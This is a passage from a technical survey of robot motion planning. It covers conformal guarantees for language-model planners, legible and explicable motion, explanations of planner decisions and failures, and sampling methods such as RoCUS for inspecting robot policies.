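The threshold comes from about 400 labelled examples. For each one, the error is one minus the probability that the language model gave to the correct option. If the conformal margin for these errors is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2, or 20 per cent. With probabilities of 55 per cent for the plastic bowl and 30 per cent for the metal one, both options are above the threshold, so the robot asks. At 90 and 5 per cent, only the plastic bowl is above it, so the robot would use that bowl without asking.

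For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences and score each sequence by the lowest probability given to any of its correct steps. This limits the error rate for the entire task without a union bound. They also make the threshold slightly stricter so the guarantee holds for 99 per cent of possible calibration sets.

The table shows the results on real robots. Simple Set adds options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold. The researchers chose this threshold so that Simple Set would plan about as accurately as KnowNo.

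| Task | Method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | matched to KnowNo | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | none | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen tasks | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | matched to KnowNo | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | none | 62% | 51% | none |

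KnowNo met both planning targets, but in the sorting task the robot asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of trials. In the kitchen, the robot completed well below 85 per cent of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee covers neither these failures nor wrong answers from the person. Detecting failures during execution requires separate monitors, such as those described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026).

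The kitchen test also included a planning comparison with another language model, GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options regardless of their content. Because of these poor probabilities, the robot had to ask for help in 86 per cent of tasks instead of 67, but KnowNo lost no accuracy, with 87 per cent of its plans correct. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends language-based planning with conformal guarantees to teams of robots.

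### When the robot changes how people move

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car does not affect how pedestrians walk. But a pedestrian may step back if the car approaches quickly, so a new plan can make the old calibration data invalid. Recalibrating changes the margin, which changes the plan, which may change the pedestrian's behaviour again.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this circular problem by changing the plan gradually. The car starts with a margin known to be safe and repeats its plan many times so the program can calculate a conformal margin q for that plan. Before switching to a new plan, the program adds an allowance for how much people could change their behaviour in response.

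The size of this allowance depends on a number κ, which bounds how far a person's path could shift for each metre by which the margin changes. If the current margin is r and q is smaller, the next margin is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

For r = 2 m, q = 1 m and κ = 0.5, the next margin is 1.33 m. Reducing the margin by 0.67 m could shift the person's path by up to 0.33 m, and adding that shift to q gives 1.33 m again. The car then collects new data and repeats the calculation.

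In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, the predicted region was meant to contain the pedestrian in 90 per cent of runs. When the program calibrated only once, coverage fell to almost zero. When it recalibrated after each change of plan but left out the allowance, coverage was also near zero at first and recovered once the margin had settled. With the allowance included, coverage stayed at the target throughout. These figures do not count collisions, and a pedestrian who leaves the region by moving away from the car may be safe.

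A second simulation, with six quadcopters, showed no such collapse. The other quadcopters had been trained to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour, so there were no collisions with any method. Calibration therefore depends on how strongly others react, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' guarantee requires a reliable bound on that reaction. The guarantee also requires a lot of data, as the program used 1,000 runs per plan for the car and 200 for the quadcopters.

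### Comparing and combining the guarantees

Bayesian and conformal methods can both give a probability of 95 per cent, but the number means something different in each case.

| | Bayesian statement | Conformal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The prior, the likelihood and the computation are right | New cases resemble the calibration cases |
| What the probability describes | This situation, given the observations so far | The average over many situations |
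| Data needed | Can start from the prior alone | At least 19 runs for a 5% error rate, 99 for 1% |
| Effect of a poor predictor | The robot may exceed its limit | The margin grows, but the average rate holds |
| If people react to the robot | Needs a model of their reactions | Needs new calibration or an extra allowance |

A conformal guarantee holds on average, so it can hide dangerous situations. Suppose a vehicle leaves its predicted region in 0.5 per cent of runs on dry floors and 5.5 per cent on wet ones, and a tenth of all floors are wet. The average is exactly 1 per cent, which satisfies a guarantee of at most 1 per cent even though the vehicle is much less predictable on wet floors. A correct Bayesian model that included the state of the floor would give a larger margin on wet floors.

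An engineer can combine the two methods by using the Bayesian model to set the relative size of the margin in each situation and conformal prediction to set its overall scale. For each calibration run, the engineer divides the error by the model's predicted standard deviation. Suppose the 95th smallest of 99 such ratios is 2.4. The robot then uses a margin of 2.4 predicted standard deviations instead of the 1.64 that a normal distribution would give for a 5 per cent limit. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.1 m for a nearby person and 0.3 m for a distant one, the margins are 0.24 m and 0.72 m.

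If the model's standard deviations were all half as large, every ratio would double and the margins would stay the same. Conformal prediction therefore corrects a model that is overconfident by the same factor everywhere. If the model is overconfident only on wet floors, the average rate still holds, but the margins there remain too small. Similarly, Ren and colleagues point out that KnowNo's coverage holds however inaccurate the language model's probabilities are, while accurate probabilities keep the lists of options as short as possible on average.

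A robot can also plan with beliefs while a separate safety check uses conformal regions around the predicted paths of people and other moving agents, as *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes. Adaptive conformal prediction updates these regions as new observations arrive, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that such methods generally provide guarantees only on average over time.

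The combined methods still need calibration data that match how the robot will be used. If an engineer obtains the ratio of 2.4 at walking pace and then doubles the vehicle's speed, people may react differently, and 2.4 standard deviations may no longer be enough.

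## Explaining a planned motion to people

People near a robot also try to predict what it will do. Someone clearing a table alongside a robot arm needs to know which cup the arm is reaching for before they pick one up. The arm can move in a way that makes its goal clear, or a program can answer questions about the motion afterwards. In both cases, the person may still misunderstand what the planner computed.

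### Inferring the goal from the path

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, modelled an observer who assumes that the robot moves efficiently. This is the exponential choice model that robots use to infer people's preferences, with the roles reversed. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, derive the probability that the observer gives to a goal G once the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q:

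P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V(S, G) − V(Q, G))

Here V is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from a given point, so the exponent measures progress towards G. The cost of the path so far cancels because it is the same for every goal.

Suppose two cups are equally likely goals, each 10 units from the hand's starting point. After a while, 6.5 units remain to one cup and 7.5 to the other, so the hand has made 3.5 and 2.5 units of progress. The probability of the nearer cup is

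exp(3.5) / (exp(3.5) + exp(2.5)) = 0.73

If the observer thought beforehand that the arm was three times as likely to reach for the other cup, the result would be 48 per cent. Doubling all costs raises the original 73 per cent to 88, so the robot has to guess how strongly a person reacts to small differences in efficiency.

### Legible and predictable motion

Motion is legible if an observer can infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. A motion often has both properties, but they conflict when several goals lie in nearly the same direction.

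Suppose the cups stand 1 m in front of the hand and 40 cm apart, and each 10 cm of path adds one unit of cost. If the hand moves straight to the right-hand cup, the observer gives that cup a probability of only 68 per cent at the halfway point. If the hand swings out so that it is 20 cm further to the right at halfway, the probability there is 88 per cent. This path is 7 per cent longer than the straight one and about half as probable under the model.

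Dragan and Srinivasa score legibility as the average probability an observer would assign to the true goal during the movement, with more weight on the early part. Their program starts from the most predictable path and changes it step by step to raise this score. The resulting paths exaggerate the movement away from the other goals, a technique animators also use, although the program has no rule for exaggeration. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the predictable path, because a swing to either side would suggest another goal.

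The score also has two side effects that matter for safety. In one example, the program moved the path much closer to an obstacle to make the goal clearer, so a planner that optimises legibility still needs a separate limit on the probability of collision. In some scenes, the score also has no maximum and keeps rising as the path gets longer and stranger. Real observers would start to think the robot was broken or doing something else, so Dragan and Srinivasa set an upper limit on the path's cost to keep the program within the range where they expect the model to describe people.

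### What observers understood

To test the model, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm, each reaching for one of two nearby objects along a predictable or legible path. One group imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Another group stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

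The second group inferred the goal better from the legible paths. Their scores, which were higher for earlier correct answers and zero for wrong ones, averaged 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones. Random guessing would average 2.5. The type of path explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores, so other differences between viewers and videos mattered far more.

In the first group, the predictable paths matched expectations better by 0.8 points on average, but not for HERB. Five more people described how they expected HERB to reach, and each gave a different path for a different reason. One thought its hand was too big to pass the other object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. The article gives a p-value of 0.28 for the human arm, which would not be significant, but it treats the difference as real, so the figure may be a misprint.

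A second experiment, with 297 valid responses, tested the limit on cost using seven paths for the moving dot. Legibility rose from the predictable path to the path with a limit of 40, but did not improve further at limits up to 320. Most viewers decided early and stopped the video, which hid the drawback of the largest limit. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident and more often correct with a limit of 40 than with the predictable path or a limit of 320. With 320, they were more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

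All these participants watched videos, whereas Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people work with a physical robot. They found that legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion. Motion planned without regard to the observer could harm coordination. Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), reports gains in task performance, trust and comfort. It also applies the same mathematics to deception, because a robot that can calculate what an observer will infer can choose a path that suggests the wrong goal.

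### Matching expectations within safety limits

An observer may be wrong about the robot's model of the task as well as its goal. Suppose a self-driving car is about to join a motorway. Its passenger expects it to merge as fast as possible, but the car's planner also counts the energy lost in hard acceleration and braking. Explicable planning looks for behaviour that matches the passenger's expectation despite this difference.

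Matching expectations can be dangerous if the person does not know about a hazard. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, therefore treat safety as a constraint. Their method, SEPS, solves the following problem:

maximise the expected total of u(x, a)

subject to expected task reward ≥ d₀ and expected safety cost ≤ d₁

The function u gives a high score to an action a in state x if the person expects it. In principle, a program can learn u by showing people pairs of movements and asking which one they expected. An earlier method, Explicable Policy Search (EPS), uses a weighted sum of the task reward and the expectation score. The weight has no natural unit, so engineers have to find it by trial and error. The limits d₀ and d₁ are easier to choose because they refer directly to task performance and safety.

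SEPS improves a neural policy in small steps. At each step, it approximates the objective and both limits with linear functions near the current policy, then takes the best step that stays within the approximated limits. Approximation errors can briefly push the policy over a limit during learning, in which case the next step reduces the violation first. The limits also apply to averages, so a safety limit of 2.5 would allow one run in ten to have a cost of 25 if the other nine had none.

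Hanni and colleagues compared the methods in two simulated tasks, with three training runs for each method, and then demonstrated SEPS on a UR5 robot arm.

| Task | What the person was assumed to expect | What the person overlooked or valued differently | Behaviour with SEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal past vases | a wide berth around the vases | hazardous areas on the floor | avoided the hazards and kept further from the vases |
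| Drive to a goal past moving obstacles | press both buttons on the way | the task rewarded a fast arrival | pressed one button, then went to the goal |
| Set a table with a real arm | place the cup near the person | a full glass stood in the way | pushed the glass aside, then placed the cup |

In the first task, the versions without a safety constraint drove through the hazardous areas, as expected. The second task is a fairer test because all the methods had a safety constraint. SEPS stayed close to the most efficient policy in both reward and safety, while EPS took a longer route to its button. On the real arm, EPS picked up the glass and moved it, which took more movements than pushing it.

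These experiments had no human participants. Hanni and colleagues wrote the expectations themselves, so the results show that the method can match a given expectation, but not that people find the motion less surprising. Matching expectations can also hide the real reasons for a movement. In the first task, someone who sees the robot keep well clear of the vases may conclude that the vases count as especially fragile in the robot's own task, when the extra distance comes only from its model of the viewer.

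### Answers to "why did you fail?" and "why this path?"

A person who is still surprised may want to ask why. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) considers two questions, why the planner failed to find a path and the contrastive question of why it returned trajectory A rather than the trajectory B that the person expected. The table gives the paper's six kinds of answer, with examples for a vehicle that passes a pallet on the left.

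| Kind of answer | Example | What the program has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The path on the right has a higher cost | the costs of both paths |
| Constraint | The path on the right would hit the pallet | constraints whose removal would permit that path |
| Algorithm | Twenty more seconds of planning would have found the path on the right | settings with which the planner finds it |
| Robot design | The vehicle is 10 cm too wide | a design for which the path works |
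| Environment | The path would be free if the pallet stood against the wall | a change to the surroundings |
| Clarification | That path is impossible, but did you mean this one beside it? | the nearest path that meets the constraints |

An explanation in terms of cost suits a person who wants to understand the plan, while a developer may learn more from an explanation of the algorithm. An engineer can use the other kinds of explanation to find out what to change in the robot or the room.

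Brandão and colleagues built two prototypes for a simulated one-armed Toyota robot. The first uses TrajOpt, the optimiser that p-Chekov also relies on. When a plan fails, the program solves the problem again with every combination of constraints. If it drops the requirement to reach a target, it adds a penalty for the remaining distance, so the hand still gets as close as it can. Among the collision-free solutions, it picks one with a low objective value, few dropped constraints and a small distance to the target. In one test, where the robot could not reach a water tap, the program reported that the plan would work without the speed limit and with the tap moved 15 cm. The number of combinations doubles with each added constraint, from eight for three constraints to 1,024 for ten.

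Another answer to the same question concerns the optimiser's starting path. Like GPMP2, TrajOpt starts from a straight line and can get stuck at an obstacle. The program tries random starting paths until one leads to a valid plan. If none does, it reports that the problem is impossible or hard.

For a contrastive question, the user enters a few positions that define B. The program then works as follows:

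1. It checks whether B breaks a constraint. If so, it searches for a valid trajectory C close to B and asks whether the user meant C.
2. If B is valid, it uses B itself as C.
3. It compares costs. If A has a lower cost than C, it gives this as the reason.
4. Otherwise, it reports that the planner would have needed a starting path closer to C.

In the test, a hypothetical user asked why the arm did not approach a handle from the front. The user's suggested path collided with an object on the robot's back, so the program proposed a similar path and reported that the robot's original path had a lower cost.

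The cost comparison accurately reflects how the planner works, because TrajOpt minimises the same cost, but it explains little. A more useful answer would also break both totals into their separate terms, as an engineer can with GPMP2's costs. The answer in the last step is less well supported, because the program infers it from the costs without running the original problem from the new starting path.

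The second prototype uses BIT*, a planner that finds a path by random sampling and keeps improving it until time runs out. To explain why the planner returned path A instead of B, the path the user expected, the program runs BIT* for longer and stops when the current path is close to B. In the test, the planner had ten seconds and went round one side of a table. With about 30 seconds, it found the expected route on the other side. This method works only if the planner would switch to B when given more time. If B has a higher cost than A, more time may not produce B.

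Brandão and colleagues evaluated the four explanations from these tests by showing them to 29 roboticists with a median of four years' experience in motion planning. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each explanation. The participants also rated how well their usual planners explained failures, with a median of 4, but that rating did not refer to the same tasks.

Three participants commented that they wanted the explanations to include why the other path took longer to find, for instance because it led through a narrow passage. Three others thought the planner should have tried several starting paths in the first place. The study did not ask anyone to predict what the planner would do in a new scene, so the ratings do not show whether the explanations improved understanding.

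### Causes of a failed action

A robot may fail even when its planner finds a valid path, for example when an arm stacks a cube and the cube falls off. In *Why Did I Fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) use causal Bayesian networks to look for the cause. Such a network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. They learned the networks from simulated attempts.

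A causal network needs arrows from cause to effect because a good predictor of failure is not always a cause. The sound of a cube hitting the table predicts a failed stack almost perfectly, but muting the sound would not prevent the failure. With the arrows, the program can set a variable to a new value and calculate only the effects of that change.

When an action fails, the program searches for the nearest situation in which it would probably have succeeded. It first tries all changes to one variable, then to two, and so on. Suppose the network predicts the following chances for a stacking task.

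| Height of release | Sideways error | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cm (what happened) | 2 cm (what happened) | 10% |
| 1 cm | 2 cm | 45% |
| 6 cm | 0 cm | 60% |
| 1 cm | 0 cm | 95% |

If the threshold for success is a chance of at least 80 per cent, the program has to change both variables and reports that the arm released the cube too high and too far to the side. If the threshold is 50 per cent, it reports only the sideways error. The person should know the threshold because it determines which causes the explanation includes.

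Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro tested the method on stacking cubes and dropping balls into a container. The networks correctly predicted roughly 70 per cent of the outcomes on real robots, so some explanations will give the wrong cause. The explanations also describe the physical task and not the planner, so a person can learn from them why the cube fell, but not why the arm released it from 6 cm.

### Counterfactuals in traffic

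In traffic, a car often manoeuvres because of what another driver seems about to do. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) introduced IGP2, which infers other drivers' goals by inverse planning. For each possible goal, it compares the best route from where the other car started with the best route that includes the path already driven. The smaller the difference in quality between the two routes, the more probable the goal. The calculation resembles the one for the two cups, but here the robot is the observer. A tree search then uses the probable goals to choose the car's own manoeuvre.

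*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar et al., 2024) introduces CEMA, a method that uses simulation to explain an autonomous car's decisions. To answer "why did you change lanes?", CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change, samples many ways the other drivers might have continued, and lets the car's planner respond to each. It then checks which features of the other drivers' behaviour best account for whether the car changes lanes.

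Suppose the car in front is slowing down and may either turn off or drive straight on. The program simulates 50 cases of each. If the planner changes lanes in 45 of the turning cases and 5 of the others, the explanation is that the car changed lanes because the one in front was about to turn. If the planner changes lanes in 45 cases of each kind, the turn was not the reason. The program can also compare the cases with and without a lane change to report the benefit of changing lanes, such as a shorter travel time.

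These answers are close to the real computation because the same planner makes the decisions in the simulated cases. But they depend on the simulated drivers being realistic and on the simulations varying the true cause. If no simulated case includes a cyclist, the method can't discover that a cyclist would have kept the car in its lane.

In Gyevnar and colleagues' user study, participants rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as good explanations written by other people, and their trust in self-driving cars increased. Neither result shows that participants got better at predicting when the car would change lanes.

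### Splitting a risk by cause and by place

A single risk figure explains little, because someone told that a path has a 37 per cent chance of failure doesn't know what to change. In *Robot Motion Risk Reasoning Framework*, Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2020) calculate the figure from separate probabilities for each cause and each position on the path. They had in mind missions such as the 2007 search of Utah's Crandall Canyon mine, where a robot failed on all four runs. The causes included a blocked borehole, a dirty lens and a tangled tether. A planner that considers only collisions would miss most of them.

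Let r be the probability that one cause stops the robot at one position, given that the robot got that far. The risk of the whole path is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

with one factor for every combination of cause and position. At each position, Xiao and colleagues assume that the causes are independent. They do not assume this along the path, because a robot that has already driven through mud is more likely to get stuck in the next muddy patch.

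The article's example is a tethered drone that flies around an obstacle in 12 steps. The published probabilities give a total risk of 37 per cent, or 38 per cent with the article's rounding. The following breakdown is also based on those probabilities.

| Cause | Risk from this cause alone | Total risk without this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 18% | 23% |
| Sharp turns | 8% | 32% |
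| Tether touching the obstacle | 17% | 25% |

The separate risks add up to 43 per cent, more than the total, because two causes can be present on the same run and the drone can fail only once. The right-hand column avoids this confusion and shows an operator what a change would achieve. Removing the tether would help almost as much as keeping well away from obstacles.

Breaking the risk down by place shows people which steps of the planned motion are most dangerous. The sixth step after the start has the highest risk, at 11 per cent, because the drone makes a right-angled turn close to the obstacle and its tether begins to touch the obstacle. The risk also depends on how the drone got there. If it reached the same position from the other side of the obstacle, its tether would touch two corners instead of one.

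The breakdown can also explain a choice that looks reckless. In another of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a robot can squeeze through a narrow passage or take a roomier path around it. A conventional score based only on obstacles and visibility rates the roomier path as better. Counting length, turns and the tether as well gives the narrow passage a risk of 14 per cent and the roomier path a risk of 31 per cent.

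Xiao and colleagues chose the probabilities by hand and did not test them against real failures or show the breakdowns to users. A breakdown explains a plan faithfully only if the planner used its figures to choose that plan. Risk allocation divides a permitted risk among waypoints before the robot moves, so a waypoint's allowance is a weak indication of the danger there.

### Naming the rule at stake

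People more often justify a movement with a rule than with a percentage. A program can also give a rule if the planner scores its candidate paths with formulas in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, a formula can express "always stay at least 2 m from pedestrians". Evaluating the formula can give a margin as well as true or false. If a path's smallest distance from a pedestrian is 1.6 m, it breaks the rule by 0.4 m.

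When the pedestrians' movements are uncertain, so is the margin, and a risk measure has to summarise it. The smallest distance on a path may average 2.5 m over all predictions but 1.6 m over the worst tenth, which is the CVaR. The path then satisfies the distance rule under the mean but violates it under CVaR. The explanation can name the rule, the size of the violation and how cautious the planner was.

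Li et al.'s *Learning A Risk-Aware Trajectory Planner From Demonstrations Using Logic Monitor* presents LogicRiskNet, a network that learns caution from human demonstrations. The network's structure comes from logical formulas and its parameters from the demonstrations, so an engineer can see which risk measures matter to the demonstrator. In tests on real driving data, the planner's trajectories closely imitated how the experts handled risk. *Learning an interpretable logic monitor for risk-aware and socially-compliant trajectory planning* (2025) also starts from the idea that people adapt their handling of risk to the details of a task and that robots can learn this from them.

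In these methods, people supply the formulas or at least the kind of rule. *FLoRA* (2025) describes a method that also learns how the rules fit together, because writing rules by hand requires careful tuning and may miss details of real driving. It works with two-stage planners, in which a proposer generates several trajectories and a scoring rule picks one. The rule faithfully explains the choice among those candidates. But if the proposer is a neural network that never generated a trajectory that slows down, the rule can't explain why the car did not slow down.

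A readable model can also check a finished plan made by a separate planner, which *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls interpretable monitoring. *Interpretable Run-Time Prediction and Planning in Co-Robotic Environments* (2021) uses a decision tree to predict whether a mobile robot is about to get in someone's way and identify which part of its behaviour is responsible. If the monitor makes the robot change course, the tree explains the change, but an explanation of the original course still has to come from the planner.

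### Testing an explanation

An engineer can test whether an explanation is faithful by removing the stated cause and planning again, but testing one change at a time is not always enough. If a pallet and a ladder both block the right-hand side, removing either one alone does not change the path, and the test would wrongly rule out both as causes. The searches by Brandão and by Diehl and their co-authors avoid this mistake by also trying combinations of changes.

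Higher trust is weak evidence that an explanation helps people. Suppose a robot would succeed in 80 of 100 situations and fail in the other 20, and people decide each time whether to rely on it.

| Explanation | Reliance when it would succeed | Reliance when it would fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 65% |
| Reassuring but uninformative | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74% |
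| Informative | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 90% |

The reassuring explanation raises trust by the same amount whether the robot is right or wrong. Because the robot usually succeeds, this increases the share of correct decisions, but people also rely on the robot in three more of the situations where it fails. A user study therefore has to include failures and count them separately. The legibility experiments compared people's guesses with the robot's actual goal, but the robot always reached that goal in the videos, so the experiments can't show whether legible motion would also make people trust a robot that is about to fail.

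## Finding situations that reveal how a policy behaves

A program can explain a planned path by comparing its cost with that of another path. A neural policy computes no such costs, so an engineer has to run it to see how it behaves. It is hard to choose which situations to run it in. A hundred ordinary runs may show nothing unusual, and a search for the worst possible run may find a situation that the robot will never encounter.

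Inspection by example searches for situations that are likely to occur and in which the policy shows a chosen behaviour, such as swerving. It treats the policy as a black box, so an engineer who can run the policy can inspect it without understanding its weights.

### Images that fool a classifier

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, applied this idea to image classifiers. The user chooses a confidence, for example 100 per cent confidence that an image contains a sphere, and the program looks for likely images that produce it. Bayes' rule gives

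p(image | confidence = target) ∝ p(image) × p(confidence = target | image)

Very few images produce exactly the target confidence, so the second factor is zero almost everywhere and can't guide a random search towards the target. Booth and colleagues replace it with a normal curve centred on the target, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target is 100 per cent, an image with a confidence of 95 per cent gets 61 per cent of the weight of an exact match, and one with a confidence of 80 per cent gets 0.03 per cent.

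In one test, the program found a computer-drawn scene of cubes and cylinders, and the classifier was 97.1 per cent confident that the scene contained one sphere. When Booth and colleagues removed a small red cylinder, its confidence fell to 0.1 per cent.

The Bayes-TrEx paper also compares the method with searching a test set of 10,000 handwritten digits. Only 12 of these images left the classifier undecided between two digits. They covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs, while Bayes-TrEx found examples for 38. For 84 of the test images, the classifier's confident prediction differed from the label, but people had labelled 60 of those images wrongly.

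The 38 pairs came from an image generator that draws rather blurry digits. With a sharper generator, the search rarely found an undecided case. A search that finds little or nothing always needs a check, because the search itself could be at fault. Booth and colleagues therefore trained another classifier to be undecided on purpose, and the same search found examples for all ten pairs they tried. This suggests that the original classifier is rarely undecided about realistic digits.

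### How RoCUS chooses situations

*RoCUS* (Robot Controller Understanding via Sampling; Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to robots. It searches over tasks instead of images, where a task is a complete description of a situation, such as the positions of all obstacles and the goal.

The prior π(t) gives the probability of each task t. It should reflect the environment where the robot will work, even if the training data came from elsewhere.

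A behaviour measure b turns each trajectory into a number. Many measures are averages along the path:

b = (1/L) ∫ V(x) ds

Here L is the length of the path and V(x) is a quantity at each point, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Zhou and colleagues also measure path length, speed, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), deviation from a straight line and legibility. Their measure of speed near obstacles is an average that weights each point by one over its distance from the nearest obstacle. If a robot covers half its path at 1 m/s, 0.5 m from an obstacle, and the other half at 2 m/s, 2 m away, the weights are 2 and 0.5, and the weighted average is 1.2 m/s. Designers seldom train a policy for all of these qualities, so some emerge unplanned.

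In matching mode, the user gives a target value b*, and the likelihood of a run is proportional to exp(−(b − b*)² / 2σ²). Bayes-TrEx leaves the width σ to the user. RoCUS calculates it from a number α between 0 and 1, so that a share α of ordinary runs falls within √3 × σ of the target. For example, an engineer looking for runs that take 60 seconds might set α to 0.1. If 10 per cent of ordinary runs take between 55 and 65 seconds, σ is 2.9 seconds. A run of 65 seconds then has 22 per cent of the likelihood of an exact match, and a run of 70 seconds has 0.2 per cent. A smaller α gives samples that show the behaviour more clearly but are less like ordinary runs.

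In maximal mode, the user wants as much of a behaviour as possible, so there is no finite target. The program first expresses b as a number z of standard deviations above its average, then converts it to

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

and uses a target of 1. Average behaviour gives β = 0.5, two standard deviations above average give 0.88, and four give 0.98. Going from four to ten adds less than 0.02, so an extreme situation gains little from being even more extreme and cannot make up for a tiny prior probability.

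The following table applies this to a self-driving car in a city. The likelihoods are invented and express how strongly the car swerves.

| Situation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps towards the car | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.0500 | 83% |
| A farm animal stands on the road | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 | 2% |
| Ordinary road | 0.899 | 0.01 | 0.0090 | 15% |

A search for the strongest swerve would return the farm animal. Most of RoCUS's samples would show the pedestrian, and the engineer would learn more from these about how the car will behave in the city. In the country, where the priors might be 0.01 for pedestrians and 0.05 for farm animals, 78 per cent of the samples would show the farm animal, even though the car's policy is the same.

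These percentages describe only the situations in which the car swerves. The engineer has to estimate how often it swerves separately, using ordinary runs.

Real tasks have too many possible situations to list in a table, so RoCUS uses Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which works like the earlier sampler for forbidden cells. At each step, the program changes the current task slightly and runs the policy in the new task to find the new task's likelihood. If the current situation is the pedestrian, it would accept a proposed move to the ordinary road 18 per cent of the time and a proposed move to the farm animal 2 per cent of the time. If the controller makes random choices, the program also samples the random numbers, so it can repeat any run exactly.

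Each search in the experiments collected 10,000 samples and discarded the first 5,000, which might still have depended on the starting task. A search took one to three hours on an ordinary computer with a graphics card.

### What the samples revealed

Zhou and colleagues tested RoCUS on two simulated tasks. In one, a point-sized robot crosses a square arena from one corner to the opposite corner, past randomly placed obstacles. In the other, a seven-joint Franka arm reaches for a target on either side of a divider under a table.

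Each task had three controllers: a random tree (RRT), a dynamical system that steers straight for the goal and bends the motion around obstacles, and a small neural network. The network learned by imitating smoothed RRT paths in the arena and by reinforcement learning on the arm. The table gives the average value of each measure in ordinary runs and in RoCUS's samples.

| Behaviour sought | Dynamical system | Neural network | Random tree |
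|---|---|---|---|
| Arena: little deviation from a straight line | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.378 → 0.301 | 0.470 → 0.162 |
| Arena: small distance from obstacles | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.262 → 0.218 | 0.312 → 0.241 |
| Arena: large distance from obstacles | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.312 → 0.442 |
| Arm: short path of the hand | 0.934 → 0.623 | 0.958 → 0.691 | 3.741 → 1.192 |

Every average moved in the intended direction, which shows that the sampler works. The engineer learns more from looking at the sampled situations themselves.

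For nearly straight paths, the random tree's samples had obstacles on both sides of an open diagonal corridor, as expected. The dynamical system's samples also tended to have obstacles at the two ends of the corridor. The system's formula keeps steering the robot around an obstacle after the robot has passed it, and obstacles at the ends happen to keep the path close to the diagonal.

The imitation policy mostly passed to the left of the diagonal, and Zhou and colleagues got the same result when they restarted the search from other tasks. Since the network's structure favours neither side, they attribute the bias to chance in the training data or the training itself. In the policy's samples, obstacles were also very close to its path. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the smoothing of the demonstrations, which pulled the paths tight around obstacles. On a real robot with imprecise motors,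 passing this close could cause collisions. Both explanations are plausible, but Zhou and colleagues do not report retraining the policy to test them.

RoCUS helped to repair the dynamical system controller for the arm. This controller reached the target in fewer than 15 per cent of runs, although it always succeeded when it had to move the hand without the rest of the arm. Because failures were so common, Zhou and colleagues searched instead for successes, the targets where the hand ended up closest to its goal. All of them were on the left. On the right, the forearm or elbow was more likely to catch on the edge of the divider, which the controller did not take into account. Zhou and colleagues increased the clearance around the divider from 7–10 cm to 20 cm. The best samples then came from both sides, and they describe the improvement in the success rate as drastic but give no new figure.

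### Keeping the most extreme runs

A simpler method is to run the policy in N random situations and keep the k runs that show the behaviour most strongly. The kind of situation it finds depends on N. In 100 drives through the city, the car would meet about ten pedestrians and probably no farm animal, so the top ten runs would mostly show pedestrians. In 10,000 drives it would meet about ten farm animals, and the top ten runs would almost all show them.

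Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect with the dynamical system in the arena. When N was small, the selected runs did not show the diagonal corridor. When N was large, they showed a completely open corridor but not the obstacles at its ends.

An engineer could avoid this problem by keeping a fixed share of the runs, such as the top 1 per cent, whatever the value of N. This comes close to RoCUS with α = 1 per cent, except that it treats all selected runs as equally important and drops those just below the cut-off. Its main disadvantage is that getting 5,000 such runs takes 500,000 random ones. RoCUS needs 10,000, although its successive samples resemble each other and so provide less information than 5,000 independent runs.

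### What sampling can miss

RoCUS can only find situations that the prior includes. If the engineer's model of a warehouse has no glass doors, no sample will show the robot driving into one. The engineer must also specify which behaviours to look for. A search for jerky motion will not reveal that the robot tends to park in front of a fire exit, because it measures only jerk.

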